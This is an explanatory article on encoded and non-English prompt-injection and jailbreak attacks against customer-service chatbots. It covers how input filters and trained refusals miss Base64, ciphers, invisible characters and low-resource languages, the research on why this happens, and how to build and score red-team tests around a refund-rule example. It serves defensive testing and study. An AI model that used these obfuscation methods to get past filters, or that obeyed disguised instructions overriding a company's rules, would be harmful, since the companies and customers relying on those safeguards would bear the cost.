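# Encoded and non-English attacks on customer-service chatbots

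## How a support agent is built and what its rules are

Many companies, including shops, airlines and banks, now use support agents, which are systems in which a language model answers customers in a chat window. Some can also look up orders, cancel them or issue refunds. The company gives the agent rules, for example that nobody gets a refund after 30 days, and some users try to get past them by arguing or inventing a story. They may also write the message in a code such as Base64, which turns text into a run of letters and digits, or in a language other than English. This can work because a model can often read text that the checks around it miss.

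Support agents are also common outside large firms. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) searched a public web archive for 17 chatbot plugins, ready-made add-ons that small businesses install on their sites. They found the plugins on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. The search left out the larger commercial platforms, so the true number of support agents is higher.

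### The path of one message

Suppose a customer types, "My lamp arrived broken and I would like my money back." In a well-equipped system, an input filter, which is a separate program or model, inspects the message. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes using several filters together. Simple rules check the message's length and look for forbidden words. A small model flags questions unrelated to the business, another looks for attempts at manipulation, and a moderation service looks for hate speech and harassment. If the filters flag the message as unsafe, the customer gets a stock reply and the request goes no further.

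A filter can run at the same time as the main model instead of before it. In OpenAI's software this is the default. The model starts answering immediately, and the filter interrupts it if it finds a problem. This saves time, but a company whose agent can pay refunds has to make sure the filter finishes checking before the agent pays one.

Few companies train the main model themselves. SecurityWeek's *Beware* describes the usual arrangement, in which the chatbot sends each customer's message to a general-purpose model run by a provider such as OpenAI, along with the company's standing instructions, called the system prompt. Anthropic's *Customer support agent*, a guide for developers, builds a system prompt for an invented insurer. The prompt contains the agent's name and manner, facts about the products, opening hours, five sample conversations and a short list of rules, including that the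 agent must not mention competitors or make promises it has no authority to make.

The application may then add retrieved documents to the model's input. A search step picks passages from the help pages or returns policy that seem relevant to a broken lamp.

A support agent needs tools to get live information, such as an order's delivery date. A tool is a function in the company's software that the model can request but cannot run. The model writes the function's name and inputs, such as an order number. The company's program runs the function and returns the result, which the model uses to write its reply. OpenAI's sample order agent has one tool that tracks an order and another that starts a refund. OpenAI advises companies to rate every tool as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as whether its effects can be undone and how much money is involved, and to have a person approve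 large refunds.

Tools spread quickly once they are easy to switch on. The most popular plugin that Kaya and colleagues examined introduced them in February 2025. Two months later, 144 chatbots were using them, and 42 of those had functions that the site's own developers had written for jobs such as order tracking.

Before the customer sees the reply, an output filter may check it for personal data or statements that would embarrass the company. Many agents lack several of these parts. Kevin Breen of the security firm Immersive Labs told SecurityWeek in 2024 that many company chatbots had no protections of their own and relied on the provider's.

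### Refusals and policy rules

Two different kinds of limit apply to the agent's answer. One is refusal. The provider trains the model to decline harmful requests, and this behavior carries over to every application built on the model. If a customer of the lamp shop asks how to build a bomb, the model should decline even if the shop's instructions never mention bombs.

A policy rule is a limit that the company sets, such as a 30-day window for refunds. A refund isn't harmful, and no provider trains a model to refuse one on day 31. The rule exists only as a sentence in the system prompt or a condition in the code around the model. An agent can therefore reliably refuse harmful requests in every language and still grant refunds that the policy forbids.

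Whether the company enforces the rule in code or states it in the prompt makes a great difference. If the refund function itself compares the date of purchase with today's date, it returns an error on day 31 whatever the customer writes, in any alphabet. If the rule is a sentence in the prompt, the customer's message can affect whether the model follows it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this is fragile because a model doesn't separate instructions from data. It predicts what comes next from a single stretch of text. He recommends using ordinary code to restrict what the system can do, rather than relying on keeping bad text away from the model.

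Providers train their models to rank the texts they receive. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises the ranking from several vendors' documents. The provider's safety rules rank highest, followed by the provider's platform prompt, the company's instructions and then the customer's message. Retrieved documents and tool results carry no authority. But the ranking is only a habit the model learned in training, and it helps only if the developer puts each text in the right place. Anthropic's sample code puts only the sentences that introduce the agent in the field for system instructions. It puts the list of rules in an opening message labelled as the customer's, which in this ranking gives the rules no more weight than anything the customer types.

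Kaya and colleagues tested how much strict wording in the system prompt protects an agent. They simulated a water bottle shop's sales agent with 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, and ran each attack ten times per model and setting. When the system prompt told the agent to stick to its role, ordinary customer messages never got it to write computer code, a task outside its job. But messages that tried to make the agent misuse a notification function succeeded in nearly four runs out of ten, whether the system prompt was lax or strict. The researchers had tightened only the general prompt and left the plugin's instructions for the tool unchanged, so the result shows a risk of that common setup more than a limit on what wording can achieve.

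A prompt can forbid a specific attack, such as asking for a translation. Immersive Labs ran a public challenge in 2023 on the now very old ChatGPT 3.5. In one level, the prompt told the chatbot to keep a password secret, not to translate it and to deny knowing it. According to SecurityWeek, 83% of participants got the password anyway, though that figure covers every method they used, not just translation.

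### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from the instructions of the application it runs in. A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. People often use the terms interchangeably, and Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about these attacks, has complained about this.

A customer who persuades the lamp shop's agent to refund a lamp on day 45 has carried out a prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because the model was never trained to refuse refunds. A user who gets the same agent to explain how to make a weapon has jailbroken it, because the answer violates the provider's safety training. This is also a prompt injection if the shop had told its agent to talk only about lamps. The shop very probably had, since 97% of the 219 system prompts that Kaya and colleagues recovered from live chatbots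 included an instruction to turn away questions outside the chatbot's scope. Getting the same answer from a model with no system prompt is only a jailbreak, because there are no application instructions to override.

Damianakis and Psounis draw the line this way and conclude that neither category contains the other. SC Media reports that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose lists of security risks many developers follow, instead treats jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The disagreement matters when comparing numbers, because a study of jailbreaks usually counts harmful answers, and a low count is no evidence that an agent will keep to its refund policy.

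In August 2026, OWASP again ranked prompt injection first on its list of risks for language-model applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that there are still relatively few recorded incidents.

Damianakis and Psounis write the model's input as a context *C* = ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩, where *s* is the system prompt, *u* is the user's message and *d* is the data that the application adds, such as retrieved pages and tool results. In direct injection, the attacker's text is in *u*, as when someone types instructions into the chat window to get a forbidden refund. In indirect injection, it is in *d*. For example, an attacker puts instructions in a product review, and the agent later retrieves the review while answering another customer, who receives the manipulated answer.

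The indirect route is open on some real sites. Kaya and colleagues picked 100 online shops with working chatbots and asked the bots about complaints in customer reviews. Thirteen answered with details from the reviews, so text written by strangers was reaching the model. The researchers planted no text, so this result measures exposure rather than successful attacks. Seven of the 17 plugins increased the risk by labeling retrieved text, which should have no authority, as a system instruction, which ranks near the top.

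A coded or foreign-language message can take either route. Typed into the chat it is direct injection, and in a review it is indirect.

### What a company and its customers can lose

The most obvious loss is money. Zhang (2025) points out in *Language Model Agents Under Attack* that a support agent's reply often does more than give advice, because it can authorise a concession or trigger a change to an account. A single undeserved refund costs little, but when many people learn how to get one, the company pays for closer checks and other customers bear part of the cost.

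An agent that looks up orders can also leak names, addresses and purchase histories. David C suggests estimating the potential damage by imagining the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. The conversations are valuable too, since customers type private information into them. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) describes a flaw in Dialogflow CX, a Google platform for building support chatbots, that could have let attackers take over conversations and trick customers into handing over sensitive information.

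A support agent can also give harmful answers, which can hurt the person who acts on them and embarrass the company. The plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied also run on health and finance sites, where a bad answer does more harm than it would on a shop's site.

A company also loses money when people use its support agent for unrelated tasks. It pays the provider for the agent's use of the model, so if a stranger gets a lamp shop's agent to do programming homework, the shop pays for it. Kaya and colleagues interpret the near-universal instruction to stay on topic as partly an attempt to control this cost.

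### Encoded input and other languages

Encoded input is text written in altered characters that keeps its original meaning. Damianakis and Psounis group it with language switching in a class they call obfuscation.

- **Base64** rewrites any data with an alphabet of 64 common characters, and email programs use it to send attachments. "Hello" becomes eight characters that look like a random password.
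- **Number codes** replace each character with a number, such as its place in the alphabet or in a computer's character table. "Hello" becomes five numbers.
- **Ciphers** swap letters for other letters by a fixed rule. If the rule is to move one place along the alphabet, the "h" becomes an "i".
- **Look-alike characters** come from another writing system. The Cyrillic "о" looks the same as the Latin "o" at the end of "hello", but a program that searches for the Latin word will not find it.
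- **Invisible characters** are entries in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, that leave no mark on the screen. They can sit between the letters of "hello" without a human reader noticing.

The language variants need no technical knowledge. A customer can translate the whole message, for example by asking "Where is my parcel?" in Swahili. They can also mix languages within a sentence, as in "Where is mi paquete?", or write a language in a script other than its usual one, as millions of Hindi speakers do when they type "namaste" in Latin letters.

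How well a model handles a language depends largely on how much text in that language was in its training data. Researchers therefore sort languages by resource level, often measured by a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. In one widely used division, a high-resource language makes up more than 1% of the archive, a low-resource language makes up less than 0.1%, and medium-resource languages fall in between. The number of speakers is a poor guide to resource level, because some languages with tens of millions of speakers have little text on the web.

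Most people who write to a support agent in a language other than English are ordinary customers with questions such as where their parcel is. Companies encourage them to do so. Anthropic, for example, advertises conversations in over 200 languages as a reason to use its model for support. The websites sampled by Kaya and colleagues span 93 languages. English, Spanish, German, French and Portuguese account for 81% of the sites, and the other 88 languages, including Uzbek and Bosnian, account for the rest. A shop in Tashkent would normally get messages in Uzbek and only occasionally in English.

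Odd characters are weaker evidence of bad intent than they seem. Standard Persian spelling uses an invisible character to keep certain letters from joining, and many emoji contain one that joins their parts. A filter that blocked every message containing an invisible character would turn away customers who write in Persian or use a family emoji.

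## Why a model can understand a message that its safeguards miss

A model can understand an encoded or foreign-language message that gets past a support agent's input filter or the model's own trained refusals. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but most of their evidence comes from requests for harmful content, so it applies more directly to jailbreaks than to a customer who wants a refund on day 45.

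### Safety training covers less than pretraining

In pretraining, a chat model learns to predict text from a huge collection that includes many languages, computer code and encoded data. Later, in safety training, the provider uses a much smaller set of examples to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that the model therefore has skills that safety training never covered. If it learned to read Base64 in pretraining but none of its safety examples were in Base64, it may answer an encoded request that it would refuse in plain English. They called this mismatched generalisation, because the model's ability to follow instructions extends to the unusual input but its habit of refusing does not.

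To test the idea, the researchers gave GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, both now very old, 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. They read every answer and marked it as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. When nothing was encoded, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none. In the main Base64 test, where both the request and the answer were encoded, GPT-4 answered 34% and Claude 38%. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 answered 9% and Claude none. GPT-4's increase from 3% to 9% is only two more answers out of 32, so this experiment is weak evidence that encoding the request is enough by itself.

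The older GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read Base64. In the main Base64 test, 91% of its answers were unclear and only 3% were on topic. Wei and colleagues concluded that some weaknesses appear only once a model is capable enough. They predicted that larger models would learn to read more codes, and that the gap between what models understand and what their safeguards cover would widen unless providers extended safety training to match. For example, GPT-4 could not reliably follow ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, but they thought GPT-5 might.

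Newer results show that the gap does not have to widen in languages other than English. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (July 2026), a safety benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got the top score of 1.00 both in English and on the full set of prompts, which covers English and three other languages. The other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower on the full set than in English. A quarter of the full set is English, which hides some of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53, which implies a score of about 0.49 on the non-English prompts alone. But four languages are a small sample, and the comparison does not cover encoded messages.

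Changes in safety training may be part of the reason. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training models on the text of the safety rules and teaching them to reason about those rules before they answer. In principle, a model that works out what a Base64 request means can then apply the rules to it, even if its safety training included no Base64 examples. The models in *Jailbroken* came out before this method.

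Mismatched generalisation also leaves much unexplained. GPT-4 refused 66% of the requests in the main Base64 test, so its safety training partly carried over, but the theory doesn't predict how far. The strongest attacks in the study combined Base64 with tricks that set the model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe, a separate weakness that the researchers called competing objectives. The researchers had no access to the companies' training data, so they could confirm their explanation only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described mismatched generalisation as a prominent hypothesis and said that the reasons for these failures were not sufficiently understood.

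### A filter checks the text and the model works out the meaning

If a customer sends an encoded refund demand, a filter that searches for forbidden words finds none and passes the message to a model that can decode it. A filter that is itself a language model also misses the message if it isn't capable enough to decode it. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be about as capable as the model they protect.

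Any computer can decode Base64 in a fraction of a second, so a filter misses a Base64 message mainly because the developer didn't add a decoding step. Filtering is harder when a message takes a lot of computation to understand. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that in some cases no fast filter can catch such a message.

Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message so that the sender can create the puzzle quickly but the recipient needs a long computation to open it. In the best-known design, each step of that computation depends on the one before, so adding more computers doesn't speed it up. The proof hides harmful instructions inside such puzzles, in prompts that otherwise look innocent, and constructs a model that runs long enough to open the puzzle and follow the instructions. If time-lock puzzles are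 as hard to open as cryptographers believe, any filter that runs much faster than this model can't distinguish the harmful prompts from innocent ones.

A company could avoid the problem with a filter as powerful as the model, but it would then pay for two large models and, as Ball and colleagues point out, have to make sure that the filter itself was safe. Their theorem shows that such a model can exist, though they acknowledge that its behavior is contrived. It doesn't show that GPT or Claude is impossible to filter, and it isn't a reason to accept a filter that misses Base64.

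Filters also do worse on unfamiliar text that nobody has tried to hide. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models as detectors of harmful content, from tiny classifiers to Claude Opus. Their average accuracy was 82.8% in standard American English and 67.1% across 50 dialects of English, with a low of about 56% in White Zimbabwean English. Training on examples in these dialects raised accuracy to about 97% and almost closed the average gap, so the low scores came mainly from what the filters had learned.

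Filters can't be the whole explanation, because a model with no filter in front of it can also refuse far fewer harmful requests in some languages than in others. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on 572 harmful requests in 14 languages. Llama 3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba, which has about 47 million speakers.

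### Weak training signals

Providers often teach refusal through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The provider trains a reward model to predict these choices by scoring each answer. The provider then trains the chat model to write answers that score highly.

For a preferred answer *a* and a rejected answer *b*, the reward model learns by making this quantity small:

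−log σ(*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*))

*R* is the score, and σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. The quantity is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one. A reward model that ranks only half of the pairs correctly does no better than chance. It scores a harmful answer above a refusal about as often as it scores the refusal higher, so the chat model gets no consistent signal about what to refuse.

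Lucas and colleagues reviewed 207 studies and argue that safety training after pretraining can't work well in low-resource languages because reward models are too inaccurate there. They put the models' accuracy at 49–50%, compared with 63–66% in high-resource languages. But only 18 of the studies examined low-resource languages in any depth, and the reviewers say that the accuracy figure comes mainly from one study and needs replication.

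*The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) used LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and a set of human preferences machine-translated from English. Its reward model was right 49.4% of the time in five low-resource languages (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu) and 63.3% of the time in five high-resource languages, so it wasn't very good in either group. Poor translations may also have lowered the scores.

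Newer reward models do much better. In *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained one on 72 languages. It chose the better answer 89% of the time on a test in 23 languages, 86% on another in 18, and 91% on a comparable English test. These averages could still hide weak results in particular languages, and the tests cover many kinds of answers, not only harmful ones. But they show that reward models can score well above chance outside English.

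Shen and colleagues have stronger evidence that most of the difference between languages appears during safety training. Before any safety training, 77.4% of LLaMA-2-7B's relevant answers to harmful requests were harmful in high-resource languages (those with plenty of data), compared with 80.4% in low-resource ones. In Meta's safety-trained version, the rates were 35.6% and 57.0%. Training lowered the rate in both groups, but much more in high-resource languages, so the gap grew from 3 points to 21.

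Adding safety examples in languages such as Hausa and Igbo did not fully fix the problem. When the researchers trained the model on translated examples, balanced across the ten languages, the harmful rate fell to 57.4% in the high-resource group and 70.6% in the low-resource group, so most of the new gap remained. They suspect that the model had seen too little of the low-resource languages in pretraining to learn much from the safety examples. To check, they repeated the training on a version of LLaMA-2 with extra multilingual pretraining. Both harmful rates fell by 2.4 points, and they count this as support for their explanation. But the gap stayed at 13.2 points, so the extra pretraining helped the low-resource languages no more than the high-resource ones.

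The amount of data in a language doesn't reliably predict safety either. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that after the small model Qwen2.5-7B was safety-trained with direct preference optimization, attacks succeeded 3.5% of the time in English, 6.7% in Javanese and 97.5% in Swahili. The paper classes both Javanese and Swahili as low-resource, so something other than resource level must explain the difference between them. A bad reward model can't be the cause, since direct preference optimization learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

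### The refusal direction

Some researchers look for the cause inside the model. For every token (a word or part of a word), each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in space. If harmful and harmless prompts produce points in different places, the line from one group to the other gives information about how the model distinguishes them.

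The refusal direction is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average activation on harmless ones:

*r* = *v*(harmful) − *v*(harmless)

For *n* harmful prompts with activations *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, the average is *v*(harmful) = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n*. The average for harmless prompts is calculated the same way. Wang and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts per language. They computed a direction at every layer for several positions at the end of the prompt, and kept the one most closely tied to refusal.

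Real activations have thousands of numbers. The example below has two, and all of its values are invented.

| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Averages | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (5, 1) and (7, 3) | (1, 1) and (1, 3) | (6, 2) and (1, 2) | (5, 0) |
| Another language | (1, 6) and (5, 6) | (0, 6) and (4, 6) | (3, 6) and (2, 6) | (1, 0) |

Both directions point the same way, along the first number. Suppose the model refuses whenever the first number is above 3. In English it refuses both harmful prompts and answers both harmless ones. In the other language it answers the harmful prompt at (1, 6) and refuses the harmless one at (4, 6). The model represents refusal the same way in both languages, but in the second it doesn't cleanly separate the prompts it should refuse from those it should answer.

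Wang and colleagues found roughly this pattern in real models. The refusal directions of different languages were close to parallel, and a direction computed from one language changed refusals in the others. Shifting the activations of Google's Gemma 2-9B along the English direction made it refuse every harmful request in most of the 14 languages tested. In Yoruba, it still complied with 28% of the requests, down from 58%. The researchers call the direction universal across "safety-aligned" languages, where the model already refuses reliably.

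The two groups of prompts were less distinct outside English. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when points sit in tight, well-separated groups and is near 0 when the groups overlap. For Llama 3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.24 in German, Thai and Chinese. Harmful prompts that the model answered lay between the two groups, where you'd expect the borderline cases.

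Yoruba doesn't fit this explanation well. Its score for the same model was 0.32, higher than German's, yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The researchers suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts score well because they form a compact group, even though the group is badly placed. They also note that a model has to recognise harm before it refuses, and that the two steps may take place in different parts of its activations. A study of the refusal direction could therefore miss an earlier failure to recognise the harm.

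Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language of the 14. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using the model Qwen2.5-14B. Its behavior varied enormously between languages:

| Language | Harmful requests it complied with | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
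| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Here the two measures nearly agree, and Yoruba fits the pattern too. However, the refusal direction transferred unevenly between languages. Shifting activations along the English direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. When applied to English, the Bashkir direction barely changed the model's behavior, while the Belarusian one had a strong effect. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't work reliably in any language, although the Tajik one clearly changed the model's answers in Belarusian.

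The model may still have some notion of refusal in Bashkir. At the layer used for the comparison, the Bashkir direction was almost at a right angle to the English one, but the two were more alike several layers later. The signal may appear too late or too weakly to have its usual effect. The study covers one model and relies on machine translation, which Ivanova checked through knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, so some of the Bashkir prompts may have differed slightly in meaning from the English ones. Both studies examined natural languages and did not test whether Base64 or a cipher blurs the two groups in the same way.

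### From harmful requests to refund rules

Safety training doesn't cover refund rules. The harmless prompts in the studies of the refusal direction are everyday instructions, and a refund request on day 45 looks much more like those than like a request for a weapon. So the refusal direction probably has little to do with how an agent handles the refund request, even in English. If so, translating the request into Bashkir doesn't help the customer, because there is no trained refusal to avoid, and more safety examples in Bashkir wouldn't help the shop.

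Mismatched generalisation could still affect whether a model ranks the company's instructions above the customer's. If most of the examples that teach it to do this are in plain English, it may do so less reliably in other languages and codes. The studies above didn't test this, but they give some reason to suspect it. When Shen and colleagues sent harmful requests to GPT-4, it gave a relevant response, whether an answer or a refusal, at least 98% of the time in high-resource languages and between 65% and 82% of the time in low-resource ones. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, also reports that models follow instructions less reliably in lower-resource languages.

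An agent that follows instructions badly in Igbo could help or hinder an attacker. It may overlook the 30-day rule, but it may equally misunderstand the customer's story or fail to use the refund tool. You could only find out by giving the agent the same demand in Igbo and in plain English.

The gap between what a filter detects and what the model understands carries over more easily to customer-service chatbots. A filter that looks for attempts at manipulation can miss one written in Base64 or Uzbek, whether the attacker wants weapon instructions or a refund. But hiding the text helps only if the filter would have flagged the plain version. A customer who politely lies in English about a delivery date has no reason to encode the message, because it contains nothing the filter would detect.

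Checking the agent's action is easier than checking the message. Ball and colleagues also proved a limit on output filters, but they note that these filters are trivial to build when it's easy to tell whether an output is harmful. For example, a filter can check the order date to tell whether a refund breaks a 30-day rule.

A model can decode a demand and still refuse it. Damianakis and Psounis classify prompt injections by the part of the model's decision they interfere with, and they treat making text hard to inspect separately from giving the model a reason to comply. Base64 only makes the text hard to inspect. Once the model decodes "[refund demand, encoded]", the demand is the same as if the customer had typed it in English, and the same rule against granting it applies. Damianakis and Psounis found that real attacks usually combine several techniques, which makes sense if hiding a message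 is rarely enough to get the model to obey it.

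## What a test case looks like and how it is scored

To find out whether encoding or translating a request changes what a support agent does, a tester sends both the original and the altered version and compares the outcomes. The table shows the parts of such a test for the lamp shop, with placeholders for the messages.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule under test | No refunds more than 30 days after purchase |
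| Order record | One lamp, bought 45 days ago |
| Plain control | "[refund demand, English]" |
| Variant | "[refund demand, Swahili]" or "[refund demand, encoded]" |
| Expected behavior | The agent declines, explains the rule in the customer's language and does not use the refund tool |
| Scoring rule | The attack succeeds if the shop's payment records show a refund |
| Harmless twin | "[refund request, Swahili]" from a customer who bought the lamp 12 days ago and should get the money back |

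### Choosing the rule and the request

The rule has to be precise enough that anyone can tell whether the agent broke it, such as "no refunds after 30 days" rather than "be fair about refunds". *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of tests for conversational agents, numbers each item in a company's policy. Each test adds a customer script that the agent can't see and the relevant rows of the company's database. The rows matter because the agent should grant a refund request on day 12 but refuse an identically worded one on day 45. A judge model then lists the numbered items that each test would violate, which also helps a tester spot rules that no test covers.

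The request has to be one that the agent sometimes refuses in English, because otherwise the Swahili version can't do better. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe how they chose suitable prompts for MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. They tried about 12,000 prompts on 12 systems and kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two. They then favored prompts that most of the systems had answered safely, so that an attack could turn safe answers into unsafe ones. Two people picked 24 of the best 75 prompts in each of 11 categories of harm, preferring short, direct prompts that would survive rewriting.

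They also picked the settings for each attack using about 15 separate prompts that weren't scored. Their benchmark covers jailbreaks of models without tools, but a company testing its refund rule can copy this step. If a tester tries 20 Swahili wordings and compares the most successful one with a single English wording, luck alone will make Swahili look more effective.

### The plain control

The plain control is the same request in ordinary English. Maple and colleagues ran their 264 prompts on eight open models, first unchanged and then rewritten as jailbreaks. They measured the effect as the drop in safe answers, which they call the resilience gap:

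gap = *N*(plain) − *N*(attack)

*N* is the share of answers that don't violate the benchmark's safety standard. It was 88.92% for the plain prompts and 81.35% for the jailbreaks, so the average gap was 7.57 percentage points. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain prompts, so someone who had run only the jailbreaks might have wrongly blamed the attacks for the full 18.65% of answers that were unsafe.

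The comparison works only if everything else stays the same, including the model version, the system prompt, the order record and the tools. A Base64 message whose sender claims to be the shop's manager differs from the plain demand in two ways. To separate the effects, the tester needs four messages: the demand in plain English and in Base64, each with and without the claim to be the manager.

### The harmless twin

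Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model did what the attacker wanted. A low rate doesn't always mean that a model is robust. Three of the five larger models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain prompts. These models may have been robust, but they may also have misunderstood the rewritten prompts or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, whatever it asked for. Scoring errors could also explain the result. The researchers recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores, because a system that does nothing would also score as safe.

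In a refund test, the harmless twin does this job. If the original demand was simple, the twin can use the same words, with only the purchase date in the order record changed. An agent that refuses the Swahili request at both 45 days and 12 days after purchase isn't applying the 30-day rule. It may not understand Swahili well enough to issue a refund.

A Swahili twin shows how the agent treats real customers who write in Swahili. Hardly any honest customer writes to a shop in Base64, so a Base64 twin mainly shows whether the agent can read the code at all.

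### How public schemes classify the variants

A shared scheme of labels helps testers see which kinds of disguise they have left out. PIAtlas, the classification that Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026, has six classes, based on which part of a message the attacker changes. The classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 narrower types. Obfuscation, the class that includes encoded input and language switching, has eight techniques:

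| Technique | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Encoding | Writes the text in Base64, a cipher or another code |
| Language switching | Writes it in another language |
| Character changes | Uses look-alike or invisible characters, odd spacing or misspellings |
| Fragmentation | Splits it into pieces for the model to join |
| Overload | Buries it in padding or distracting tasks |
| Meaningless strings | Adds text that makes no sense to a reader |
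| Rewording | Uses synonyms, euphemisms or hints |
| Surrogate syntax | Writes it as data or program code |

The category of some borderline attacks depends on who does the translating. A customer who writes the refund demand in Swahili is switching languages. If the customer asks the agent to translate its secret password, PIAtlas classifies the attack as instruction manipulation, because it relies on the requested task and the wording is plain. Invisible characters count as obfuscation if they reach the model. White text on a white page doesn't, because the model receives ordinary words that only a human reader would miss.

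PIAtlas allows several labels per message, so a Base64-encoded demand that claims to come from the manager gets one label for the encoding and another for the claim. A model labeled 8,663 attack texts. One of the two researchers labeled 300 of them without seeing the model's choices, and the two sets of labels agreed closely, scoring 0.97 out of 1 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. Because only one person labeled the sample, the check doesn't measure how often two people would disagree.

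OWASP (2026) uses a different scheme in the prompt injection entry of its risk list. As Damianakis and Psounis summarise the entry, it places each attack on three axes:

- **Delivery surface** is where the text comes in, for example the chat window, a retrieved page or the agent's memory.
- **Propagation** is how the attack spreads. It can work in one message, take several steps, carry over into later sessions or copy itself to other agents.
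- **Encoding** is the form of the text. The values include plain text, Base64 or other obfuscation, invisible Unicode, low-resource language, and content hidden in images or sound.

The Swahili refund demand is therefore direct input, single-shot and in a low-resource language. The encoding axis names only low-resource languages, so a demand in Spanish has no obvious place on it. In PIAtlas, both demands are language switching. The scheme behind the MLCommons benchmark gives each attack a single label, for its main mechanism. Its 17 kinds of attack include encoding and invisible characters, but translation is not among those that Damianakis and Psounis list from it. A company that built its tests from that scheme alone could score well without trying any language other than English.

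### Tools that produce and run the tests

Several free tools automate much of the work. garak, a scanner from NVIDIA, sends a model many ready-made attack prompts, some of them encoded, and automatically checks the replies. PyRIT, from Microsoft, has converters that rewrite a prompt in Base64, look-alike characters or another language, and a tester can apply several in a row. With promptfoo, a developer describes an application and its rules in a configuration file, and the tool generates test messages, which it can also encode or translate.

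With these tools, a tester can easily produce variants in many codes and languages, but still has to supply the shop's refund rule, set up the order records and write realistic requests from honest customers.

Companies have good reason to keep their finished tests private. Maple and colleagues withhold their attack prompts and the code that generates them, partly because publishing them would help attackers. They also worry that developers would train models on the published prompts, which would raise the models' scores without making them more robust in general.

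### Checking that the variant still makes the same request

Before running a test, the tester has to check that the rewriting hasn't damaged the message. This is easy for Base64 because a program can decode the text and compare it with the original letter by letter. Maple and colleagues throw out prompts with broken or incomplete rewriting and replace them with others of the same type.

A translation can't be checked as exactly. A machine translator can turn a demand for a refund into a question about the refund policy, or omit the number of days. The agent then correctly pays nothing, and the tester records a successful defense even though the agent never received the original demand. Translation errors can also make the agent appear to fail. If the translator turns "45 days ago" into "4 or 5 days ago" and the agent relies on the customer's stated date, it may approve a refund that appears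 to be within policy.

Researchers sometimes use a second model to measure how close two texts are in meaning. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a study of jailbreaks in Indian languages, reports such similarity scores between English and Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. These scores can reveal a badly wrong translation. But "I bought it within 30 days" and "I didn't buy it within 30 days" share nearly all their words and may score as very similar, although only the first qualifies for a refund. A fluent speaker should read the translation of any test that depends on a date or a "not".

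### Refusals, compliance and garbled replies

A reply in a language the model handles badly may be neither a refusal nor compliance. For example, the agent may write broken Swahili, repeat the customer's message or explain how to track a parcel, without either applying the refund rule or paying a refund. Many researchers therefore use a third label, usually called "invalid".

The choice of what to do with invalid replies can change a result enormously. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) includes a count of how GPT-4o labeled replies to harmful requests by Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. In English, it marked no replies as invalid. In Swahili, it marked 88 replies safe, 129 unsafe and 94 invalid. Those counts can produce three different attack success rates:

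| What the tester does with the 94 invalid replies | Success rate in Swahili |
|---|---|
| Keeps them in the total but doesn't count them as successes | 41% |
| Leaves them out altogether | 59% |
| Counts every reply that isn't safe as a success | 72% |

A tester who reports all three counts lets readers work out whichever rate they need.

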